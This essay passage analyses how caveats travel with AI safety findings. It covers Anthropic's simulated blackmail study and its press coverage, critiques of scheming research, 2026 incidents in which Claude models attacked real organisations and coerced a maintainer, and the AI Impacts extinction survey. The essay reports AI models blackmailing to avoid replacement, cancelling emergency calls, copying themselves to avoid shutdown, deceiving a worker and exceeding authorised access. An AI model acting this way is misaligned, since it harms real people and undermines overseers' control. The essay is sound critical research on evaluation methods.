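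People are still extrapolating well beyond the data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines others' projections, which estimated newer models' horizons from their Epoch Capabilities Index scores. At an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, and 41 times as long as in Google's. Kwa et al. (2025) had warned that doubts about whether their results apply to real work, along with future changes in the trend, accounted for most of their uncertainty about the forecast. They put this warning in the caption of a chart halfway through the paper, and the chart's error bars don't include either source of uncertainty.

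## Anthropic's blackmail experiment

Many AI safety claims first appear on company websites, where conference rules don't apply. *Agentic Misalignment*, a study in which AI models blackmailed an executive at a fictional company, appeared on Anthropic's website in June 2025, so no conference reviewer could ask for missing caveats beforehand. The researchers later released a preprint, but preprint servers don't require a limitations section either.

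The lack of formal peer review was normal for the field. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that people did not intend. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies had been formally peer reviewed.

### The set-up and the rates

Anthropic had reported the behaviour a month earlier in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the company's tests of the new model. The June study extended the test to 16 models from several developers.

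*Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes the set-up. Each model handled email for a fictional company and had the mission of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company was changing direction and that an executive was about to replace the model and was hiding an affair. The researchers discouraged milder responses, for example by telling the models that the other decision-makers were unavailable and would not change their minds. They counted a response as blackmail only if a language model judged it to be an attempt and an automatic text search confirmed the address and the threatening words.

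Willison's blog post, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, reproduces the study's first chart, which covers five models. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 each, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. The 100 runs repeated one scenario, so the 96% figure measures how consistently Opus 4 responded to that scenario, not how often it would blackmail someone across the situations an office assistant might meet.

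In a more extreme test, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to emergency services. Seven of the ten models in the published chart canceled it in more than half of their runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

### Where the authors put the caveats

Anthropic disclosed the main caveats prominently, although no rule required it to. Its chart is titled "Simulated Blackmail Rates Across Models", so even someone who sees only a screenshot can tell that the scenario was artificial. Screenshots of METR's time-horizon graph circulated without a comparable warning.

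The sentence that states the main finding includes the caveat about narrowed options: models misbehaved "when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals". Anyone who quotes the whole sentence repeats the caveat. In a separate statement beginning "So far", the authors wrote that they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

They left a subtler caveat for the conclusion. The prompts placed the important facts next to each other, which may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect. The models may have used the affair because its inclusion suggested that it was meant to be used. This weakness could matter as much as the narrowed options, but fewer readers will have read that far.

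Anthropic also explained the narrowed options better than most compulsory limitations sections explain a study's limitations. It wrote that real workplaces usually offer more alternatives, which would make a model more likely to raise its concerns or find another way. It also said, in a passage quoted by Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened*, that restricting misbehaviour to one category made it easier to track and compare across models. This explanation covers most of Ross and Zaidi's four-part recipe.

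Even so, Summerfield and colleagues gave the experiment's authors too little credit. They write that the authors "admit" in supplementary materials that the scenario ruled out other ways to meet the goal. A reader of that critique could easily conclude that Anthropic had buried this caveat, when it is in fact part of the main finding.

Aengus Lynch, one of the study's authors, was less careful in a post on X after the system card came out in May. He wrote, "We see blackmail across all frontier models - regardless of what goals they're given". As quoted by the BBC, the post leaves out that the experiment narrowed the models' options. As with the time-horizon graph, the people who made the claim were among the first to drop a caveat.

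### Five news reports

The table shows whether five reports from large news organisations included three of the caveats. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) are about the May system card. Fortune's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) is about the June study. Six days later, Fortune (2025) ran a story from the news agency AFP about deceptive AI in general. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* is a profile of Anthropic.

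| Report | Date | Scenario was artificial | Options were narrowed | No known case in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | May 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Axios | May 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Nolan, Fortune | June 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AFP, in Fortune | June 2025 | Partly | No | Partly |
| CBS News | November 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |

Five hand-picked reports can illustrate how caveats survive or disappear, but they cannot give a rate for the press as a whole.

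The reporters handled the first two caveats better than one might expect. Nolan mentions the limited options in the summary at the top of the article and later quotes the authors on them. CBS News gives the experiment only a few paragraphs in a long profile, but still mentions that Anthropic designed the test "to leave Claude with few options".

The AFP story is the weakest of the five. Its second paragraph reports that Claude 4 "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer", and nothing in the story indicates that the engineer and the affair were invented. Further down, it mentions that for now such behaviour only emerges when researchers stress-test models with extreme scenarios. Careful readers could infer that nobody had seen it in ordinary use, which is why the table has "Partly" twice.

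None of the five states the third caveat outright. The BBC and Axios published before the June study and could not have taken it from there, but Nolan and CBS News could have. It would have fitted in a sentence, and *Good Models, Bad Choices* includes all three caveats in a short article. The third is probably the most useful to most readers, because it answers the question of whether this is already happening at work.

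There were also errors in how the numbers were reported. Nolan writes that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate, at 79%, but the chart with that figure covered only five of the 16 models.

Some speakers have even omitted the instructions that produced a result. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a July 2025 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. Hinton told the audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers planned to replace it, and concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". Apollo Research, which checks AI models for deceptive behaviour, ran the test, and the transcripts show that a person had told the chatbot to care about its goal. Leaving out that instruction is much like leaving out the sentence about the client in the invented bookkeeping paper.

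### The dispute over staged scenarios

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compare scheming research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Anecdotes excited researchers, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" when it saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of a chimpanzee called Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them. Summerfield and colleagues fear that AI researchers may be prompting the behaviour they report in a similar way.

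Critics of the blackmail study accept that it shows models can produce harmful behaviour. They object that it reveals little about how inclined models are to behave this way, or how common the behaviour would be in the real world, because nobody knows what the same models would do in a less contrived scenario.

Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that much of the alarm about scheming comes from the cover story. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better might waver between the two, and nobody would find this alarming. They consider it formally equivalent to many reported cases of scheming, in which the conflicting instructions concern something like shutting down. The comparison fits the blackmail study less well, because Anthropic's researchers arranged the opportunity for blackmail but did not instruct the models to threaten anyone.

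Two of the general complaints in *Lessons from a Chimp*, that the field relies on anecdotes and often lacks control conditions, also apply less to this study. (The paper notes that not every criticism applies to every study.) Anthropic published rates, and when the researchers removed the threats to the models and to their goals, the models behaved harmlessly with one exception. This control shows that the threats mattered, but not how often a model would choose blackmail if it also had a decent alternative.

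The May system card has some evidence on that. According to the BBC, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 had a "strong preference" for ethical ways of avoiding replacement, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when the scenario allowed them. The blackmail rate with more options was presumably well below 96%, and would have been a far better headline figure for anyone deciding whether to give an AI model access to company email.

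People who defend staged tests mostly argue that the tests are meant to find failures early. Jan Leike, who heads safety work at Anthropic, told Axios that such behaviour justifies robust testing, because models gain the means to do harm as they become more capable. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said in the AFP story that "what we're observing is a real phenomenon". Summerfield and colleagues would probably agree with much of this. They think scheming is possible in theory, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

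Commentators disagree more sharply about how to interpret the results. A commentary published by LawAI describes the blackmail as perhaps the clearest example of "emergent, goal-directed misbehavior". *Good Models, Bad Choices* draws almost the opposite conclusion, that the need for a skilled team to elicit blackmail is a sign of how safe current models are. The first interpretation gives too little weight to how much the researchers arranged, while the second depends on ordinary users not creating similar conditions by accident.

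The blackmail test can be compared to a car crash test. Engineers choose the speed and the wall to learn how a car fails, and people don't take the result as an estimate of how often cars crash. But engineers already know from other evidence that cars do crash. In 2025 there was little comparable evidence of AI models causing harm outside staged scenarios, so a reader could reasonably wonder whether the blackmail test represented anything at all.

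Summerfield and colleagues praise researchers who label their findings as preliminary, but observe that others still cite these findings as firmer evidence than they are. They give examples but don't count how often this happens. One example is the story that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

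### Harm to real systems in 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to hack a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's products.

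Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records.

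These incidents differ from the blackmail study in several ways that affect which of its caveats still hold.

| | Blackmail study, 2025 | Incidents reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's task | Handle company email and pursue a harmless business goal | Hack a fictional company |
| Purpose of the harmful act | Avoid replacement or protect the goal | Complete the assigned exercise |
| Victims | Fictional | Real organisations |
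| Legitimate options | Closed off on purpose | In two cases, closed off by accident |
| Setting | Simulation | Evaluation connected to the real internet |

The caveat about real-world use still holds if read exactly as worded. The 2025 paper reported no known instances of "this type of agentic misalignment in real-world deployments". The 2026 incidents took place in evaluations, not deployments. They were also of a different type, because the models were pursuing the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign that they had other goals or tried to hide their actions.

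Someone who remembered the 2025 study's caveat more loosely, as "AI models only misbehave in simulations, where nobody gets hurt," would now be wrong.

A separate incident is slightly closer to the blackmail scenario. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the critics' employer, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In this case, the testers had deliberately connected the model. The institute, which first reported the incident on 4 August, found that the model had created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. This was coercion of a real person, but it happened in a test and involved no threat to replace the model.

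The blackmail scenario was artificial, but that caveat is less reassuring than it used to be, because a fictional scenario protects outsiders only while the model cannot reach real systems. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation and kept attacking it. When Anthropic reran parts of the session with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged this more often but was about as likely to go ahead. Only an unambiguous statement that it was connected to a live public system stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of the reruns.

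The incidents partly support the caveat about narrowed options. One of the models, which Anthropic had not released, began attacking outsiders after its assigned target automatically shut down, leaving it with no legitimate way to finish. In reruns, Anthropic told this model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. Having a way out therefore made a great difference, as the 2025 paper had suggested. But nobody had planned the dead end, which weakens the assumption that models will face such choices only when researchers construct them.

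The report's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the clues that the internet was real were scattered across them, so these models did not need a tidy arrangement of facts to behave recklessly. Whether a model would blackmail someone if the affair were buried among thousands of dull emails is a separate question, so the report does not bear on the "Chekhov's gun" problem.

### When a caveat expires

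The words "So far" show that a caveat could become outdated, but they are easy to lose in a paraphrase such as "No such case is known", which sounds permanent. "As of June 2025, Anthropic knew of no such case" is only slightly longer, and a reader in late 2026 would know to check whether it still holds.

Blackmail rates also go out of date. The 96% figure is for a model from May 2025 and needs that date when quoted. CBS News reported in November 2025 that Anthropic had made changes and that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when retested. In May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), the company traced the behaviour to science fiction in the training data and described a remedy, teaching the model the reasons for good behaviour as well as the rules.

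The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The scenario and its code had been public for months by the time of the CBS report, so newer models could have learned to recognise the test. Anthropic has a similar worry about its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do in a real one.

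The 2026 reports also show how quickly a reassuring explanation can lose support. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and promised to update the post if details changed. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, because the models had apparently believed their targets were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. It conceded that the models' own statements had been too weak a basis for its confident account in July.

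In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often in runs where it stated that the situation was real. Some readers may take this as evidence that the test understated the danger, an interpretation that also depends on trusting what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

A company can correct its own website within weeks, which is harder to do with a published conference paper. But the correction does not change articles that already cited the first version, and anyone who relies only on the July post will repeat an explanation Anthropic has since withdrawn.

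## How citing works repeat caveats, with the extinction-risk survey as example

In 2022 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning researchers about the future of AI. By spring 2023, writers and speakers were telling the public that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. This claim leaves out some of the survey's caveats.

### What the survey asked

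AI Impacts reports in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" (for example, a rapid rise in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%. A quarter of respondents gave it 0%, and 48% gave it at least 10%. On average, respondents gave 50% to the two good outcomes combined and 31% to the two bad ones.

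An "extremely bad" outcome could be a disaster short of extinction, so AI Impacts also asked some randomly chosen respondents about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the likelihood that future AI advances would cause this, and 10% for the likelihood that human inability to control AI would cause it. Logically, the second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause this outcome. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be due to chance, since different people answered each question, or that people found the more specific story more believable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups had only 149 and 162 people, compared with 559 for the question with five outcomes.

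The popular claim could therefore come from either the 48% or the 10% median for loss of control. That median means that at least half of those 162 people answered 10% or more. A newspaper could print a version with the main caveats, though it would be clumsy: in a survey that 17% of those contacted answered, about half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if machines come to outperform people at everything.

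AI Impacts made some of these caveats easier to find than others. Its summary of results refers to "respondents" and quotes the phrase "extremely bad", but the response rate is in the methods section. The first version of the page, from August 2022, also opened with a warning that the results were preliminary and more likely than usual to be inaccurate. The May 2023 version no longer had this warning.

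### From respondents to "all AI researchers"

AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of the survey. Nine are press articles or interviews, five of them in The New York Times, and the tenth is an academic paper on law and AI. Conference rules on limitations sections do not apply to the nine press pieces.

The claim also spread through talks. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quotes a 2023 presentation in which Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said that "50 percent of AI researchers" believe there is at least a 10% chance of extinction "from our inability to control AI". The last phrase suggests that the figure came from the question with 162 answers. BroBible's headline left out the 10%.

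In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for TIME, Tegmark (2023) compared AI to an asteroid that half of all astronomers thought had at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He first wrote that a recent survey had shown that "half of AI researchers" gave AI such a chance. Later in the essay, he wrote "half of all AI researchers" and didn't mention a survey. Both sentences link to AI Impacts' page, where readers could have found the caveats. Futurism quoted the first sentence in an article about the essay.

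*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports the survey more carefully. It gives the number of people surveyed, names the two conferences, attributes the 48% to "respondents" and quotes the words "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". But it leaves out the response rate and wrongly calls the researchers attendees, when AI Impacts contacted authors of papers.

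The table compares these works with *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023), a blog post by the survey's lead author.

| Citing work | Figure is for respondents | Response rate | Outcome may be short of extinction | Assumes high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's post | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harris's talk, as quoted by BroBible | No | No | No | No |
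| Tegmark's essay | No | No | No | No |
| *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* | Yes | No | Yes | No |

All four omit the response rate, including Grace's post. Grace writes "the median respondent" at first, then "the median researcher", and asks in the title what "ML researchers" expect. As with METR's graph and Anthropic's blackmail study, someone who produced the finding was among the first to state it less precisely. Grace did explain how the money and the vague invitation were meant to reduce biased participation, which is arguably more useful to readers than the percentage alone.

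The book's website also shows that people with strong opinions can cite carefully. Its authors think that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would justify shutting down the field, so they did not need to overstate the survey's results to make their case.

### How much the missing response rate matters

A low response rate is a problem only if the people who responded differ from those who didn't. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give an answer of 10% or more, the share among everyone contacted would be about 28% instead of 48%. That would still be a striking result, but it would be wrong to describe it as half.

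AI Impacts' *FAQ*, also by Grace, argues that a bias this large is unlikely. The invitations did not mention risk, and the organisers paid people to take part. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 5%, as everyone else. These people are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about AI risk.

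These are good arguments, but much of the evidence comes from the 2023 survey. 95% of respondents finished that survey, so few can have left because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The 2022 survey is weaker on this point because only 73% finished it. If all 179 respondents who did not answer its question with five outcomes would have given "extremely bad" a probability below 10%, the share of respondents giving it at least 10% would fall from 48% to 36%. That is the worst case, and people also leave surveys for other reasons.

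Critics of the claim have also misread the survey. AI Impacts showed each version of the extinction question to a random subset of respondents, but some critics saw how few people had answered one version and concluded that the rest had skipped it. Because the subset was random, its small size makes the sample imprecise but not biased. Grace partly blames such misunderstandings on the "terse" write-up of the 2022 survey. A fuller description of the method might have prevented this mistake and some of the overstatement.

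A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic doubt that none of the works in the table mentions. The commenter suspects that the answers mean very little, because researchers will supply a number when a survey asks for one. Grace and colleagues take this doubt seriously, noting in their limitations section that AI experts are not experts in forecasting and that small changes in wording moved some answers a great deal. They also cite another group's experiment in which laypeople's estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was put.

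Tegmark's asteroid comparison leaves out this caveat entirely. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but the respondents had nothing comparable to work from. Grace makes a more modest case for the survey in the *FAQ*, arguing that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the old claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction.

### The larger survey of 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

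| Question | Answers, 2022 | Gave at least 10%, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559 | 48% | 2,704 | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | 149 | Under half | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 162 | At least half | 661 | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | Not asked | – | 655 | 41% |

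The entries "under half" and "at least half" follow from the medians.

Harris's version still held in the newer, much larger survey, where 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% when asked the question about control. But the 48% figure that the book's website cites fell to 38%, a drop too large to be chance. The website still gives only the 2022 figure, although it includes quotations from 2025. An accurate citation can become misleading when a newer result is available, just as the 96% blackmail rate is misleading without its date.

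Grace and colleagues put one caveat in their abstract, which reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, "depending on how we asked". Anyone who quotes the range will be reminded that the wording of the questions affected the answers. The abstract omits the response rate, which is in the limitations section.

The press preferred the median. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority thought there was a 5% chance. In fact, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, many of them much higher. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, summed up the result as "Overall, they put the odds at around five percent", which is the median; the mean was 9%. Both reports suggest that researchers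 agreed on an estimate, but the survey's clearest result was how much they disagreed. Ten months earlier, Grace had warned about a different misreading, that "median 5%" means that 5% of researchers expect disaster.

The 2022 survey became famous for a figure that sounds alarming, and some reports on its successor used a milder one, although the median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both years. A writer can make the same survey sound frightening or fairly reassuring by choosing between two accurate statistics, and a caveat about sampling would not correct that.

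Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* was more sceptical. It quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who objected that the survey had left out the leading AI ethics venues and speculated that busy senior people would ignore the invitation, leaving a more junior sample. The first objection is a fair caveat about who counts as an AI researcher. On the second, Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. The title's "Exaggerates" is much stronger than Mitchell's speculation supports.

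### An audit of citations on biological risk

Policy papers are easier to check than talks because they usually have reference lists. In November 2023 a blogger who writes as 1a3orn checked one in a forum post titled *Propaganda or Science?* The paper argued for limits on the open release of the most capable AI models, partly because they might help terrorists make biological weapons. 1a3orn looked up every source the paper cited on this point and asked whether it supported the conclusion.

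1a3orn judged that none of the cited sources was good evidence. The best were statements by Anthropic about tests whose data outsiders could not see. The rest ultimately depended on a single exercise in which people used chatbots to look for dangerous information. The exercise had no control group, so it could not show whether the chatbots had told people more than an ordinary search engine would. This caveat is decisive for a claim about what AI adds to the danger, and a reader who saw only the citations would not have suspected it.

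The audit covers one paper, chosen by a critic, and the evidence available in 2023. One person made all the judgements. Weak citations show that a paper has not proved its case, not that the danger is small. The method is still worth applying to a random sample of policy papers, with two people independently judging each citation, to estimate how common weak citations are.

### Later papers that fix an earlier one

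Researchers have studied citations within machine learning on a much larger scale, though with other questions in mind. Zhao, Cao and Ling (2026), in *Where Research Ideation Begins*, wanted to train a language model to spot weaknesses that could inspire new research. They collected cases in which a later paper on language processing took up a weakness of an earlier one. A language model read the later paper's abstract and introduction and accepted a case only if it met four conditions:

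- the later paper attributes the weakness to the earlier paper, or to a family of methods that includes it;
- the weakness is consistent with the earlier paper's own account of its methods and scope;
- the weakness is specific, and not just a general call for more experiments;
- the later paper's main contribution is an attempt to fix it.

This produced 18,279 cases from 6,116 earlier papers, or 15,491 different weaknesses after merging duplicates. Two people checked 400 cases and found that 87% met every condition. Citing authors do discuss the faults of the papers they cite, at least when they offer a remedy.

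The last condition means that the collection contains mostly technical faults. If a method is slow or fails on long documents, another group can publish a faster or more reliable one, and mentioning the fault helps justify the new paper. Mentioning a doubt about a claim usually doesn't help a new paper in this way. If a paper cited the invented bookkeeping study and added that the behaviour depended on one sentence in the prompt, it would repeat the caveat accurately, but the case would qualify only if the new paper's main purpose was to deal with that problem. A government report that repeated the caveat would not qualify, because the collection covers only research papers.

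The collection cannot show how often citing authors drop a caveat, since it leaves out papers that cite a finding and ignore its weaknesses. It also reveals little about limitations sections, because Zhao and colleagues looked for matching evidence in the earlier paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion, but not in its limitations section.

### What happens to suggestions for future work

In *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (2026), Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues extracted 72,070 suggestions for future work from 23,113 papers published between 1979 and 2025 at ACL, EMNLP and two related venues. For each suggestion, they searched for later papers that might have acted on it and used a language model to judge whether any had done so at least in part.

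The model classified 50% of the suggestions as taken up by later papers, but this figure is probably too high. Two people checked 200 of the classifications and often disagreed with each other. The stricter checker rejected over a quarter of the model's positive classifications, and correcting for those rejections gives an estimate of about 37%.

Almost half of the suggestions were about fixing a weakness in the authors' own study. Suggestions of this kind are the closest to caveats, and later papers took them up least often.

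| Type of suggestion | Number | Taken up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a limitation | 35,529 | 44.7% |
| Extending the work | 21,800 | 53.8% |
| A new direction | 10,643 | 53.7% |
| An application | 4,096 | 65.8% |

Boriceanu and colleagues suggest that limitations may be harder to fix, or less attractive as topics for new papers. They also grouped the suggestions into 14 themes. Defence against adversarial attacks, the theme closest to AI safety, had the lowest rate, at 37.3%. This may not mean that researchers neglect safety problems in particular, because the groupings are rough and newer themes have had less time to attract follow-up work.

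The study counts a suggestion as taken up even if the later researchers never read it, because the search included papers that do not cite the original. In 93% of the positive cases, the two papers had no author in common. In a busy field, someone may well test a method on more languages whether or not an earlier author recommended it. The study does not estimate how often that happens, so the 50% figure cannot measure how much the original statements influenced later work.

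Even a real follow-up study helps only some readers. If another group reruns the bookkeeping experiment without the sentence about the client, specialists will learn from the new paper that the effect nearly disappears, but someone who has read only "AI hides errors from auditors" in a newspaper will not.

### Measured distortion in medicine

Medical researchers have measured more directly what happens to a claim as people cite it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the belief that a protein called beta amyloid damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He mapped 675 citations about this belief among 242 papers. Of the citations to original data, 94% went to four papers whose data supported the belief, and the other 6% went to six papers whose data weakened or contradicted it.

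Greenberg also found papers that dropped the caveat in a single step, presenting the belief as fact while citing work that had offered it only as a hypothesis. Later authors cited those papers, so the belief seemed to gain support although nobody had added data. Tegmark's essay and the Futurism article form a very short chain of the same kind.

This was one belief in one small field, and Greenberg presumably chose it because something looked wrong. Reviews of quotation accuracy give a better idea of what is normal. They cover studies in which researchers check a sample of citations to see whether each source supports the statement that cites it. Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge combined 28 such studies of medical journals in 2015 and found errors in about a quarter of the statements. About 12% of the statements had a major error, which generally means that the source failed to support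 the statement or contradicted it. Their 2025 update put the total error rate at about 17%.

These rates don't translate directly into rates of lost caveats, because a statement can match its source fairly well and still omit the condition a reader most needs. A checker might pass Tegmark's sentence, for example, or call it a minor error, because the survey contains a figure close to half.

### Citations before and after a mandate

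No published study seems to compare how people cite papers with and without a compulsory limitations section. Greenberg and the reviews of quotation accuracy did not cover such requirements. The collections by Zhao and colleagues and by Boriceanu and colleagues include papers from before and after EMNLP's mandate, but neither group compared the two periods.

ACL 2022 did not require a limitations section, but EMNLP 2022, later the same year, did. Researchers could pick papers from both conferences with an equally important caveat somewhere in the text, then check how many citing works repeat it. If the requirement helps, citing works should repeat the EMNLP caveats more often. To allow for other differences between the conferences, the researchers could also compare their papers from 2021, when neither had the rule.

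A study of how citing works repeat caveats would need a large sample, because many citations mention a paper without stating what it found, and so have no finding to qualify. It would also have to include news stories and policy reports, which citation indexes cover poorly. The nine press pieces on AI Impacts' list might not appear in such an index.

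## Disclosure rules in clinical trials

In its 1991 requirements for manuscripts, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) asked authors to discuss limitations, according to *Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024). That was three decades before EMNLP made such discussion compulsory, so researchers have had plenty of time to measure how medical authors respond.

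Medicine also requires clinical trial teams to register their plans publicly before they have any results, so anyone can later compare the paper with the plan.

### From registration to results

Suppose researchers test a migraine drug on 400 people, half of whom take a placebo. They plan to judge the drug by one main outcome, the number of days with a migraine in the third month. They also record sleep, mood and days off work. The drug makes no difference to migraines, but the people who took it slept better. Without a record of the plan, the researchers could write a paper about a drug that improves sleep, and readers would not know that it had failed its main test.

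A trial team's first duty is to enter the trial in a public register, such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States, and state the main outcome there. In September 2004 ICMJE announced that its journals would consider a trial only if the team had registered it before the first participant enrolled. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that registrations rose substantially afterwards. Some countries also require registration by law. The US law of 2007 covers most later-stage trials of drugs and medical devices but, unlike the journals, allows teams to register up to 21 days after the first participant enrols.

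A register entry is short and often leaves the methods and analysis unclear, so the team also writes a protocol, which is the full plan, and a statistical analysis plan. Hopewell and colleagues advise that the trial's steering committee approve the protocol before anyone receives a treatment, and the analysis plan before the dataset closes. Teams may change either document for good reasons, but they should record what they changed, when and why.

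When the team writes the paper, it should follow CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a reporting guideline, which is an agreed list of items that a certain type of study must report. The first version came out in 1996, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest, which has 30 items. Several concern whether the paper matches the trial's plan. Under item 10, authors report important changes to the trial, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses, and give their reasons. Under item 28, they separate planned analyses from those they thought of later.

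Under item 30, on limitations, authors should address possible bias, imprecision, generalisability (whether the results apply to other people and settings) and, where relevant, the number of analyses they ran, because running many is likely to produce an impressive result by chance. Generalisability had its own item until 2025, when the CONSORT group merged it into this one. A separate item for generalisability would probably be better for AI safety claims, since the most common question about them is whether they hold for other models and conditions.

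Trial authors also declare their financial interests. ICMJE has a standard disclosure form for its member journals and encourages other journals to use it. In 2025, CONSORT added an item on authors' conflicts of interest alongside its existing item on funding.

Finally, laws in the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe call for teams to post results on a register within 12 months of finishing certain trials, whether or not a journal publishes them. The migraine researchers could not simply withhold their disappointing result.

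| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Register the trial and its main outcome | Law in some countries; condition of publication at many journals |
| Make the protocol and analysis plan available | Advice from the CONSORT group; policy at some journals |
| Report the CONSORT items, including limitations | Advice, unless a journal enforces it |
| State limitations in the abstract | Advice from ICMJE; policy at a few journals |
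| Disclose conflicts of interest | Journal policy |
| Post results within 12 months | Law for certain trials in the US, UK and Europe |

Caveats depend mostly on the weaker rules in this table. For instance, the US register's limitations field is optional.

### Limitations in the abstract

Medical editors have good reason to care about abstracts. *PRISMA for Abstracts* (Beller, Glasziou and colleagues, 2013) cites research showing that most users of PubMed, the main search engine for medical papers, look only at titles, and that half of all searches end without a click on any paper. Users who do click on a paper open abstracts about 2.5 times as often as full articles, so fewer than three clicks in ten open the full article, where a limitations section would be. Nobody seems to have published similar figures for AI papers.

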